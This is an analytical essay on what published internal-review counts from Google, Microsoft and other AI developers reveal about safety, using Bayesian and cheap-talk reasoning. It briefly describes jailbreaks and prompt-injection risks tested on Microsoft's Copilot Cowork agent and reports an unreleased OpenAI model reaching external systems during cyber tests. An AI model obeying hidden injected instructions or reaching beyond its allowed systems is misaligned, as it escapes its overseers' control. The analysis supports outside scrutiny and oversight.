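# What Counts of Internal Reviews Tell Outsiders About AI Safety

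## How AI companies review their own systems and what they publish about it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually have their own employees assess new models and products before release. These internal reviews can also cover one particular use of a product. In 2018, Google adopted its AI Principles to guide this work, and in 2019, Microsoft wrote the first version of its internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard. Both companies now publish regular reports on the subject.

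People outside a company seldom see its review files. They see what the company decides to publish, which often includes a review count (the number of internal reviews, published without the files). To judge this count, a reader needs to know roughly what happens in a review and what else the company could have published.

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes it as unstructured testing in which specialists imitate malicious users and look for risks that standard tests might miss. The standard tests, usually called evaluations, give a system prepared questions or tasks and score the results. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a set of answers to an international questionnaire, says that evaluations mainly address known risks, while red-teaming also looks for unknown ones. Red-teaming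 supplies evidence to a review but is a separate activity, and a company can publish a number for each.

A model card is a short, structured document that describes what an AI model does, what its developer intends it for, and how it performed in tests. Microsoft now writes similar cards for applications and for the platforms customers use to build their own systems.

A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its most capable models and deciding whether to release them. These rules cover severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Ordinary product reviews cover nearly everything else, from unfair treatment of job applicants to an AI office assistant that sends the wrong email. A large number of product reviews is therefore weak evidence about how a company handles the severe dangers.

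### A product's path through Microsoft

According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), an employee preparing a generative AI release first answers a small set of factual questions. Software then routes the release to the requirements that fit its apparent risk. Microsoft designed this step so that people without special training can get a first idea of the risk profile. The weak point is that everything later depends on these first answers, so a team that describes its product as simpler than it is will get lighter requirements. Microsoft reports that it has added quality controls to give more confidence that each assessment suits its release.

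The requirements come from the Responsible AI Standard, which Microsoft rebuilt over the past year. Core requirements apply to every model, platform service and application. Further requirements apply in particular scenarios, such as those involving agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. The product team lists what could go wrong, tests how serious the problems are, and adds safeguards. Microsoft calls these steps mapping, measuring and managing, after a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Experts from governance teams advise the product team, and assessment teams look at the results before release.

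Some products also go to a specialist group in Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI for a Sensitive Uses review. This happens if foreseeable use or misuse of the product could lead to any of the following:

- a consequential effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that decides who gets healthcare first;
- significant physical or psychological injury, as with a safety alarm in a factory;
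- a restriction of human rights, as with cameras in public places that could discourage people from assembling.

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) distinguishes "restricted uses", which carry specific limits on development or deployment, from "unsupported uses", which are foreseeable uses that the company did not design or test the system for, or that it advises customers to avoid.

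Copilot Cowork went through the whole sequence in 2026. It is an agent inside Microsoft's office software that can send emails, attach files and arrange meetings for a user. Microsoft writes that Cowork qualified for a Sensitive Uses review because of its agentic capabilities. The three criteria all concern harm to people, so none matches that reason exactly, and it is unclear from the published account which one applied.

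The Sensitive Uses team worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team, a central group of professional testers, to identify the main risks. These included jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a system to ignore its safety rules, and injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. The reviewers also listed harmful content and inaccuracy. The product team then built its own tests for these risks. Microsoft says the results showed "a higher degree of resistance" but gives no figures or baseline.

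The safeguards are easier to identify. Cowork asks for explicit approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. It uses only the data and permissions the user already has, and it refuses to assess the performance of individual employees. Microsoft offered Cowork to an early-access group in late March 2026, collected feedback, and made it generally available in June along with an application card. Outsiders can check most of the safeguards by using the product, but they can't tell from the account which ones came out of the review and which the team had planned anyway.

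### Review at Google, then and now

In Google's earlier system, a central team applied the AI Principles case by case. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) gives the fullest description. Product and research teams could request an ethics review of a planned application, mainly through an internal website. Some parts of the business, such as Cloud and Health, had customised reviews.

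Reviewers scored risk by multiplying the size of a possible harm by its likelihood and frequency. They began with "inherent" risk, the risk before any safeguards. They also considered the harm of not launching, such as withholding a medical tool that could help patients who had no alternative. A review could end in approval, approval with recommendations, or a request for more thorough rework. Reviews of models and datasets usually also produced a model card or its equivalent for data, which Google compares to a nutrition label.

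For example, reviewers of Imagen, Google's model for turning written descriptions into pictures, saw that letting it generate people freely could produce deepfakes, violent scenes and pornography. Google therefore blocked pictures of people, even in internal tests, and employees who tried the model complained. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and found that existing software could recognise the photorealistic ones. Google relaxed the rule to allow people as long as no photorealistic face appeared. The model still produced stereotyped images, and Google did not release it to the public at that stage.

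By February 2026 Google was describing a different arrangement, in which a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, approves the release of models. The far more numerous applications built on those models go through Google's general launch software, central expert risk reviews and several forums for particular kinds of application. A separate council of senior managers and board members advises on the long-term risks of AI that would match the full range of human abilities. The AI Principles, which Google revised in 2025, still guide the reviewers. But in 2022 Google mostly described teams requesting reviews, whereas in 2026 it describes reviews built into every launch. Comparing Google's figures across those years would therefore mean comparing two different systems.

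Google also releases products in stages, as Microsoft did with Cowork. Employees test them first, then trusted outsiders, then a small share of users. Each stage starts on a different date, so a review before "release" may mean a review before any one of those dates.

### Release decisions at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

Anthropic and OpenAI each organise their most important release decisions around a safety framework. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, requires Risk Reports. In these, the company sets out what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, which safeguards are in place, and whether the benefits of training or deploying the models justify the remaining risk. Anthropic publishes the reports with some passages removed and aims to have credible outside experts review them. Since April 2026, the Long-Term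 Benefit Trust, an Anthropic governance body, has been able to request such a review and must approve the choice of reviewers, according to the policy's change log on Anthropic's website.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recounts that the first version of the policy tied capability levels to required safeguards, with a promise to pause if the company could not put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Outsiders could check the old policy against events fairly mechanically, but to check the current one they have to judge the quality of a written argument.

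OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments, oversees the process. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and advises the company's leadership on whether to deploy the model. The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds. If a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, safeguards must also protect against harm during development.

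OpenAI (2026) has also published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices line up with new laws. Microsoft's own safety framework has the same name. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber tests.

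Meta has also published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, grades and compares AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index credits Meta with explaining in more detail than before how it identifies risks and imagines possible attacks. It also recommends that Meta make its thresholds measurable and set up a way to audit whether it follows the framework.

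### Four kinds of published claim

Most of what AI companies publish about their reviews is a count of activity, a description of the process, a case study the company chose, or a set of results for a named model. These differ a good deal in how outsiders can use them.

Activity counts are totals of work done, and they tend to appear in annual reports. Microsoft, for example, says in the key takeaways at the front of its report that between July 2025 and June 2026 it reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI features or products before release. Such a total indicates that a company spends effort on review, but does not by itself show what the reviewers found.

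Google's paragraph on its launch forums describes a process. Such descriptions fill much of the annual reports and most of the safety frameworks. Readers can learn from them who should examine a product and in what order, and critics can quote them if the company departs from the process. The descriptions don't show whether staff followed the process in any particular case.

Case studies are more concrete. Microsoft says testers of its image generator MAI-Image-1 found a small problem where prompts such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children without asking for them. The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would now block some harmless pictures. This account is useful because it describes the problem, the change and the change's drawback. But Microsoft chose which case to publish, and a company with a few good stories and many bad ones could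 publish a similar account.

Of what companies publish, results for a named model come closest to something an outsider can test. Alongside Gemini 3, Google published a report explaining how it had measured the model against the danger thresholds in its safety framework and why it judged the model safe to deploy. Other researchers can run comparable tests on the same model and dispute the findings. Companies usually publish such results when they release a model, in a model card or a longer technical report. OpenAI also publishes test findings with each of its most capable models. The drawback is that each document covers only one model, while a review count may cover thousands of features that never get a document of their own.

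Some AI companies also report through the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework, named after a process that the G7 group of large economies started. Participation is voluntary and open to developers, firms that deploy AI and other providers. Each company answers the same questionnaire, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes the answers on its website. Microsoft's and Google's answers appeared within three days of each other in April 2025.

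The common format lets readers compare two companies' answers side by side. The opening section covers how a company classifies risks, how it tests whether a system is fit to leave development, and whether it draws on independent experts. Most answers are free text, and a few are just "yes". The section has no questions about how many systems the company reviewed or what the reviewers decided, so nearly all the answers describe process. Microsoft took part in an informal task force on version 2.0, which shortens the reporting and adds topics such as agents.

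Several groups depend on this material. Microsoft writes that customers in regulated industries need confidence in their AI suppliers, and it presents its disclosures as reassurance for regulators, customers and users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists policymakers, journalists, clients, consumers and investors as the people who can use information about AI companies. Legislators drew on the index's first edition, published in 2023, for the transparency rules of the European Union's AI Act and for a bill in the US Congress.

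### How open the companies are overall

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no items about what they disclose, from training data to the effects of their models after release. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists the fall among its main findings on responsible AI. It also found that almost all leading developers publish capability test results, but results on tests of safety, fairness and similar qualities remain sparse.

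Part of the fall is real, because a few companies stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed before. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published the computing power and energy used for its model, but it did not do so in 2025. The size of the fall is uncertain. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original criteria, so the two years are not fully comparable. The set of companies also changed, with Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI entering for the first time and scoring low, though the 2025 average would still be only about 46 without them.

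The table gives the scores of six companies that the index covered in both years. The 2024 scores are calculated from the changes that Wan and colleagues list. The last column shows the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades for information sharing.

| Company | Transparency Index 2024 | Transparency Index 2025 | Information-sharing grade 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | B+ |
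| Google | 47 | 41 | B- |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | not graded |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | B- |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | D+ |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | D- |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the index's history, so a commercial developer can score well. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large companies in the middle want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. They also found that companies run and report many evaluations of their main models, but often give too little detail about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests. Only some companies let outsiders test a model before release.

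The letter grades need some care, because each of the seven experts who awarded them chose how to weight the items. The experts read public evidence and the companies' answers to a survey. Besides disclosure, the information-sharing grade counts a company's record on the institute's own survey and endorsement of a 2025 public statement on superintelligence. With those caveats, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got their best grade for sharing information, above their grades for assessing risk or for the safety frameworks themselves. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with a different finding, that the largest companies had weakened earlier safety commitments.

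Neither measure helps much with review counts. Microsoft, which publishes some of the most prominent counts, was not scored in the 2025 transparency index or graded in July 2026. Both measures include items on testing before release, but neither has an item for how many internal reviews a company held or how those reviews ended.

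## Working out what was counted

In a review count, what was counted usually needs more attention than the number. "Five hundred reviews" could mean that a company examined 500 products, examined 50 products ten times each, or had 500 teams fill in a form. A reader needs four facts to tell which. The unit of review is whatever adds one to the count, such as a submission, a product, a feature, a model version or a meeting. The period is the time the count covers. The entry rule determines which projects must be reviewed and who decides that. Coverage is the share of releases needing a review that got one.

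Google and Microsoft have each published counts over several years, so these questions can be tried on real figures. The answers are patchy, but comparing one year's wording with the next reveals a good deal.

### The published figures

In December 2018, six months after announcing its AI Principles, Google reported more than 100 reviews of projects, products and deals. In 2022, it referred to "thousands" of reviews since 2019 in *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, but wrote in its annual progress update that its central review team had conducted "hundreds" that year. *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* gives a total of more than 500 for 2023.

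Microsoft keeps two counts, one for its Sensitive Uses programme and one for generative AI releases in general. Its first transparency report, in May 2024, gave Sensitive Uses totals. The *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) gave a total for generative AI cases, and the 2026 report gave both counts.

| Company | Period | Figure | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | June to December 2018 | more than 100 | reviews of projects, products and deals |
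| Google | 2019 to 2022 | "thousands" | AI Principles reviews |
| Google | 2022 | "hundreds" | ethics reviews by the central team |
| Google | 2023 | more than 500 | AI Principles reviews |
| Google | 2025 | over 350 | red-team exercises (no review count) |
| Microsoft | 2019 to about the end of 2023 | over 900 | Sensitive Uses submissions |
| Microsoft | 2023 | 300 | Sensitive Uses submissions |
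| Microsoft | 2019 to June 2026 | over 1,900 | Sensitive Uses submissions |
| Microsoft | July 2025 to June 2026 | over 450 | Sensitive Uses submissions |
| Microsoft | 2024 | more than 1,300 | generative AI cases |
| Microsoft | July 2025 to June 2026 | nearly 2,500 | generative AI cases |

Google's figures are hard to reconcile. In the 2023 update, Google says it "more than doubled" its reviews to more than 500, so the 2022 total was probably around 250, which agrees with "hundreds". But "thousands" since 2019 means at least 2,000 in about three and a half years, or nearly 600 a year. Google would have had to hold far more reviews in earlier years than in 2022, yet it describes a growing programme. A likelier explanation is that the two figures cover different things. Cloud, Health and consumer hardware had their own review processes, and the larger figure may include those or short consultations.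 Google doesn't explain the difference. Combining "thousands" with the doubling would suggest thousands of reviews a year, which neither statement supports.

By February 2026, Google's annual report no longer included the review count. Google now writes that its AI launches undergo expert review, but gives no number. The nearest figure is the 350 or more exercises that its Content Adversarial Red Team completed in 2025. That figure being lower than the earlier count of 500 reviews does not show that Google was reviewing less, because one review might draw on several red-team exercises or on none.

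### One system, eleven reviews

LaMDA was a Google language model built for conversation, which people outside the company could try through an app called AI Test Kitchen. According to Google, it had gone through eleven distinct AI Principles reviews by the end of 2022. That year, a council of senior executives completed two reviews of LaMDA and decided to put testing and safeguards ahead of a quick release. It is unclear whether the eleven include those two.

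So one model added at least eleven reviews to Google's running total. The 500 reviews of 2023 would have covered about 45 systems if each had needed eleven, or 500 systems if each had needed only one. The real figure is presumably somewhere in between, but readers can't narrow the range using the count.

Reviewing the same model repeatedly can be a good sign, because a new version may have new abilities, and a model that was safe as a research demonstration may not be safe in a search engine. Eleven reviews of LaMDA could easily have protected people better than one review each of eleven harmless tools. The count misleads only readers who mistake it for the number of systems reviewed, and Google could prevent that by also publishing the number of distinct systems.

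Microsoft's count probably contains repeats too. In its 2024 cases, Microsoft saw more teams upgrading the model in an existing product, adding images or sound, or supporting more languages. The teams behind Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, consulted the company's experts on their plans for managing risk before every release cycle. If each consultation counted as a case, a product with monthly releases would add twelve cases a year.

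### Four descriptions of the same 2,500

Microsoft repeats the figure of nearly 2,500 throughout its 2026 report but changes how it describes it. In the key takeaways, Microsoft describes it as a count of "product and feature reviews". Two pages later, Microsoft says it "conducted pre-release reviews" for nearly 2,500 features or products. In a summary of the year's progress, it says it "assessed" nearly 2,500 releases. In the chapter on release decisions, which describes the process most fully, it says nearly 2,500 cases "were submitted to receive guidance from experts".

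These four descriptions make different claims. Copilot Cowork, for example, is one product with two releases, first to an early-access group and then to everyone. Submissions and assessments can also differ, since a team could submit a case in June that the experts assessed in July, or submit one and then abandon the project. All four descriptions can be true together only if each submission concerned one feature or product and one release, and ended in a finished assessment within the same twelve months. That is possible, but it seems more likely that Microsoft's writers used the words interchangeably.

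The cautious reading is that Microsoft received nearly 2,500 submissions. Microsoft described its 2024 figure in almost the same words, as cases submitted for guidance from experts, which suggests that both numbers come from a log of submissions. This reading is also the best for comparing the two years, because it uses the same unit for both.

The Sensitive Uses figure is just as ambiguous. In different places Microsoft refers to more than 450 reviews, more than 450 cases and more than 450 submissions. These counts can differ, as an example from the first report shows. The team building Copilot for Security, a tool for people who defend computer networks, submitted its project because it thought the project might meet the criteria. The Sensitive Uses staff confirmed that it did, and Microsoft describes the detailed work on risks as starting after that. Presumably some submissions fail at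 the confirmation step, and a count of submissions would include them even though they never had a full review.

Adding the 450 to the 2,500 would probably count Cowork twice, because it is a generative AI product that also had a Sensitive Uses review.

### Periods that do not line up

Microsoft's generative AI figures cover calendar year 2024 and July 2025 to June 2026, leaving out the first half of 2025. The count rose about 90%, from 1,300 to 2,500, but the midpoints of the two periods are eighteen months apart, so the yearly growth rate is closer to 55%.

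The Sensitive Uses totals are cumulative from 2019, so subtraction can give the count for a missing period. Taking Microsoft's latest 450 submissions from the running total of 1,900 leaves about 1,450 up to June 2025. About 900 of those had arrived by around the end of 2023. The other 550 came in over roughly eighteen months, or about 370 a year. The inputs are all rounded and the cut-off date for the 900 is approximate, so the result could be off by several dozen.

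Even so, the two series have clearly grown at different speeds. Sensitive Uses submissions rose from 300 in 2023 to about 370 a year and then to 450. For every 100 generative AI cases, there were about 28 Sensitive Uses submissions in 2024 and 18 in the year to June 2026. The newer releases may have been more routine, teams may have split their work into smaller submissions for the general process, or reviewers may have applied the Sensitive Uses criteria more narrowly. The totals are consistent with all three explanations, which have different implications for safety.

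### Who has to come in

Most of Google's reviews in 2022 began with a team's request, so that year's count partly measures how willing teams were to ask. If careful teams asked often and careless ones never did, the total would miss the projects most in need of review. In 2023, Google wrote that it conducted AI Principles reviews for all generative AI projects. Most of that year's reviews concerned the use of generative models in products, so a good part of the doubling from 2022 may come from the wider rule and the number of such projects.

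Microsoft has a stricter rule for Sensitive Uses. Employees must report any project whose foreseeable use or misuse meets the criteria. But someone on the project still has to notice that it meets them. The Copilot for Security team had help from a Responsible AI Champion, an employee who advises colleagues on these rules. If a team overlooked the criteria, its project would not be counted, and readers could not tell from the total that it had been left out.

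The agent figures for 2026 give a rough idea of how the rule works in practice. Microsoft says that 30% of the nearly 2,500 releases were related to agentic AI, which is about 750. It also says that more than 30% of the 450 or so Sensitive Uses cases concerned agents or similar autonomy, which is about 140. If both percentages are right, no more than about a fifth of the agentic releases had a Sensitive Uses case of their own. Yet Microsoft says it sent Cowork to that review because of its agentic capabilities. Such capabilities alone can't have been enough to require a review, unless some cases covered several releases. An outsider therefore can't predict from the published rule which agents will get a Sensitive Uses review.

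None of these totals gives coverage, because coverage also depends on how many releases should have had a review. In an invented example, 1,400 releases needed a review in the first year and 1,300 got one, so coverage was 93%. Two years later, 5,000 needed a review and 2,500 got one. The count almost doubled, but coverage fell to 50%. A company could truthfully publish the rising count while half the releases that needed a review went out without one.

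Microsoft says its 2024 reviews included every flagship model it added to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which customers use OpenAI's models, and every release of its own small Phi models. These claims about narrower groups are more useful than the large total because outsiders can list the Phi releases and ask about any one of them. Google's claim to review all generative AI projects is broader but harder to use, since nobody outside has a list of the projects and Google doesn't define what counts as a project.

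Microsoft may already have most of what it needs to publish coverage more widely. In September 2024 it released an internal dashboard that tracks which parts of the company have started using its review software and whether they have completed the requirements.

A count of reviews can also leave out work done outside them. Google lists several efforts that didn't come from formal reviews, including changes to how YouTube finds misinformation and a more private way of training the Gboard keyboard. A company that does much of its safety work during ordinary product development might report few reviews and still be careful.

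### Percentages without a base

Companies sometimes publish how much a count changed without giving the count itself. In 2022, Google wrote that reviews whose remedies included a model card or data card (the version for datasets) had increased by 68% in a year. That could mean a rise from 25 such reviews to 42, or from 250 to 420. Google wrote in the same post that fairness-testing consultations had increased by 100%, again without giving a starting figure.

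Without the base, readers also can't tell whether the remedy became more common. If 100 of 200 reviews led to a card in one year and 168 of 400 did in the next, the number of cards would rise by 68% while the share of reviews leading to one fell from 50% to 42%. Google's statement would be accurate, but a reader would probably think that share had risen.

A company can easily avoid this by publishing the underlying numbers, as Google did in its 2022 update. It reported that a group of volunteer advisers had grown by more than 460%, from 75 people to 423. Readers can see from those numbers that the percentage is so large because the group started as a small pilot.

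Microsoft's best-known percentage of this kind is that generative AI made up 77% of Sensitive Uses cases in 2024, but the discussion of those cases gives no total. For 2023, Microsoft's previous report gave both the percentage and the total, nearly 70% of 300, or about 210 cases. If 2024 had about 370 cases, as the subtraction suggests, roughly 285 of them involved generative AI. On the same estimate, there were between 85 and 90 other cases in each year, so generative AI accounts for all the growth. The percentages alone could equally have meant that the number of other cases was falling.

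A percentage of a percentage can mislead even when the total is given. Microsoft said in 2026 that nearly 30% of Sensitive Uses cases were custom systems for particular customers, and that nearly 21% of those were in healthcare and life sciences. Out of 450 cases, that is about 28, or 6%, but someone reading quickly might remember that a fifth of all cases were medical. The 6% excludes any medical products Microsoft built for general sale.

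### How much effort goes into each review

Dividing a count by working days gives a first sense of scale. A year has about 250 working days, so Microsoft's 2,500 cases come to ten a day, and its 450 Sensitive Uses cases to just under two. Google's 500 reviews in 2023 also come to two a day.

A figure of ten reviews a day doesn't show how long each one took or whether it was hurried. Different people can work on many reviews at once, and a review that stays open for six weeks adds one to the total, just like one that closes in ten minutes.

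Dividing by staff has a similar problem. In 2022, Google had more than 200 employees working full time to put responsible AI into practice. If all of them had shared the following year's 500 reviews, each would have handled two or three. But many of those people presumably wrote training courses or built tools. If only 30 were reviewers, to pick a number for illustration, each would have had about 17 reviews a year, or one every three weeks. If each review also needed four reviewers, each person would have worked on about 67, or more than one a week. The workload depends almost entirely on how many people review and how many of them work on each case, and the count doesn't include either number.

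An average time per case would hide the differences between cases. Before Microsoft released Copilot Health, a service that answers questions using people's medical records and data from wearable devices, more than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries helped evaluate it, along with members of the public. The product team also ran large automated tests and red-team exercises, and worked with the Office of Responsible AI on a Sensitive Uses review. Adding another language to an existing assistant probably needs only a small part of that work. If 2,000 of the 2,500 cases took one hour each and the other 500 took 40 hours each, the average would be about nine hours, even though no case took close to nine hours.

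Microsoft's red-team figures suggest that scrutiny is spread unevenly across cases. The company's central AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about one for every 25 generative AI cases in the year to June 2026. The two periods overlap by only six months, and one operation may cover several products. Still, most cases must not have had their own operation. That may be a sensible way to use scarce specialists, since product teams also run tests and many releases carry little risk. But it means the case studies, with their clinicians and red-teamers, are a poor guide to the typical case.

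### When software does part of the reviewing

Microsoft's account of its general review process has changed with each report. In May 2024, Microsoft described senior experts who went through each team's tests and safeguards and could add requirements before launch. A year later, it described experts from across its responsible AI community and a wider network of employees who prepared teams for review to help manage the volume. By 2026, software was sorting releases by risk and assigning the requirements. Experts still give guidance in the latest account, but where Microsoft gives the total of nearly 2,500 cases, it doesn't state how many an expert examined closely. The count almost doubled while the process was changing, so some of the increase may come from reviews that took much less human time.

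In 2023, Google was similarly merging its AI reviews into its general risk management system, and a company-wide process before launch compared early designs with laws, standards and the AI Principles. Launch software and expert reviews now both handle applications, so "review" could mean a required page in a launch form or several weeks of argument among specialists.

Automation lets a company ask the same questions about every launch, including those whose teams would never have asked for a review, so coverage may rise a great deal. Reviewers also get more time for difficult cases if they no longer have to read hundreds of simple ones.

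A count of reviews is a much weaker sign of effort when software can handle the simple cases. If a person has to read every file, 2,500 reviews require a substantial staff. With software, an extra review takes almost no work, and the count will rise whenever the company launches more products. Software can also repeat a mistake across many reviews. A human reviewer who misjudges a product makes one mistake, but a badly written sorting rule sends every product of a certain kind to the wrong requirements, and each of those products still adds one to the total.

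A single number can't describe a mixed system like this. Readers would need to know how many cases the software cleared by itself and how many a person examined. It would also help to know how often a later check moved a case into a higher risk group, because that is direct evidence of whether the sorting works. Outsiders would learn more from the results of Microsoft's own quality controls on this step than from another rise in the total.

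## Weighing a count as evidence

Suppose a reader knows that a company's 500 reviews covered 500 different products and that a person read every file. The reader still has to decide what the count is evidence for. It might support the claim that the company does reviews, that its reviews are good, or that its AI systems are safe. Reviews are good if the reviewers find most of the serious problems and can get a product changed or stopped.

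A count of reviews is strong evidence that a company does reviews, weaker evidence that the reviews are good, and weaker still that its products are safe. A company that reports 500 reviews almost certainly does reviews, since otherwise it would have had to invent the number. Good reviews also depend on skilled reviewers, enough time, and managers who listen, and a company can hold 500 reviews without any of these. Safety depends as well on how dangerous the product is to begin with and how people use it. A low-risk product can be safe even if its review was careless, and users can misuse a carefully reviewed product in a way nobody expected.

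### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A reader has to estimate both probabilities. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally probable either way, so it should not change anyone's mind.

The ratio works on odds. A belief of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and a belief of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, because 80 is four times 20. The rule, which is a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

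posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the reader's odds before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 4 give a probability of 4/5, or 80%.

The economist Paul Milgrom used this rule to define good news in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). He called a signal neutral if it is equally probable at every level of quality, and good news if it becomes more probable as quality rises. For example, if nobody knows how often a machine breaks down, a month without a breakdown is good news about the machine.

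If a careless company would publish a review count almost as readily as a careful one, the count is almost no evidence either way, because the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1. People often estimate only the probability that a careful company would publish a count. They find that it is high and take the count as a sign of care.

### An invented company with 500 reviews

Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to be strict, meaning that its reviews are good, or lax, meaning that they are mostly a formality. The company then reports that it completed 500 reviews last year.

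Suppose a strict company would report such a figure with probability 0.9, and a lax company with probability 0.8, since short and repetitive reviews add to the total just as thorough ones do. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125. A reader who started at even odds would raise their belief that the company is strict from 50% to about 53%.

Now suppose the company adds that 40 of the 500 cases ended with the product stopped or substantially changed, and an independent examiner who has seen the files confirms it. A strict company might make such a statement with probability 0.6, since some strict companies fix problems before the formal review and others keep such details private. A lax company would make it with probability 0.1, because it would seldom have 40 real cases to show the examiner. The ratio of these probabilities is 6, which raises the odds that the company is strict from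 1.125 to 6.75, or a probability of about 87%.

Without the examiner, a lax company could easily make the same statement by describing small edits as substantial changes. If its probability of doing so is 0.4, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the belief reaches only about 63%. The strict company's probability is 0.6 in both cases, so all of the examiner's value in this example comes from making the statement harder for a lax company to make.

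Readers who start with other opinions end up in other places:

| Evidence | Belief starts at 20% | Belief starts at 50% | Belief starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 reviews | 22% | 53% | 82% |
| 500 reviews and 40 unconfirmed cases | 30% | 63% | 87% |
| 500 reviews and 40 confirmed cases | 63% | 87% | 96% |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. A reader who thinks that lax companies rarely publish counts might use 0.5 instead of 0.8 for lax companies, and the count alone would then raise a 50% belief to about 64%. Another reader might suspect that lax companies are more eager to publish counts because they have nothing better to offer. With 0.8 for a strict company and 0.9 for a lax one, the count would lower the belief to about 47%. The exercise is useful because both readers have to say how they think a lax company would behave, which is what they disagree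 about.

The same method can put rough numbers on the other two claims. If a company that does reviews would report such a figure with probability 0.8, and a company that does none would invent one with probability 0.05, the ratio is 16. A reader who was undecided about whether the company does any reviews would become about 94% sure that it does. Most people already believe that the largest AI companies do some reviews, so in practice the count would barely change their beliefs.

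Suppose 90% of a strict company's products go a year without an escape (a serious fault that passed review and was found after release), compared with 70% of a lax company's. A reader who thinks a company is equally likely to be strict or lax should expect 80% of its products to get through the year without one. The count of 500 raises that to 80.6%. Even the confirmed statement about 40 cases raises it only to about 87%, and certainty that the company is strict would raise it only to 90%.

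### Larger counts and repeated counts

Milgrom proved that a higher count is better news for every reader, whatever they believed before, only if the likelihood ratio keeps rising with the count. So 1,000 reviews are not necessarily better evidence than 500.

Review counts may well break this condition. A strict company might hold back many of its products, release 300 and review them all, while a lax competitor releases 1,000 and reviews half of them. The lax company would report 500 reviews and the strict one 300, so the larger count would point to the lax company.

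Repeated annual counts also add little evidence beyond the first, because a company that published a count last year will probably publish one this year whether it is strict or lax. The ratio for each later report is therefore close to 1, and the belief should stay near 53%. If a reader treated five annual counts as separate pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 1.125, the belief would wrongly rise from 50% to about 64%. Similarly, for the statement about 40 cases, the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 have to describe companies that have already published a count, or the reader will use part of the same evidence twice.

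### Statements that cost nothing to make

An unconfirmed statement is weaker evidence because of the speaker's motives. Economists have studied this problem as "cheap talk", meaning statements that affect the speaker only through what the listener does next.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use an invented job applicant, Sally, to explain the problem. Rayco, the company she applies to, has a demanding job that suits an able person and an easier job that suits a less able one. If Sally would be happiest in the job that fits her, she can tell Rayco how able she is, and Rayco can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better, she will claim to be able, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

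This hurts Sally if she is able. In Farrell and Rabin's numbers, Rayco gains 1 from putting an able person in the demanding job, 3 from putting a less able person in the easier job, and nothing from a mismatch. If Rayco thinks Sally is equally likely to be able or less able, giving her the easier job is worth 1.5 on average and giving her the demanding one is worth 0.5. So Rayco gives her the easier job, even if she is able and says so. A strict AI company is in a similar position if lax companies can publish the same sentences about their commitment to safety.

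In general, cheap talk can carry information only if different kinds of speaker want different responses from the listener. Sobel (2007) points out in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk* that cheap talk about quality is therefore uninformative, since sellers of good and bad products both want buyers to think the product is good.

Interests can also partly overlap. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) gives the standard model of this case. In the model, a sender knows a fact that can be placed on a scale, and a receiver acts on what the sender says. The sender can credibly reveal only which range the fact falls in, and the receiver generally learns more when the two sides' preferences are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such outcomes exist, but gave a correct proof of the same theorem.

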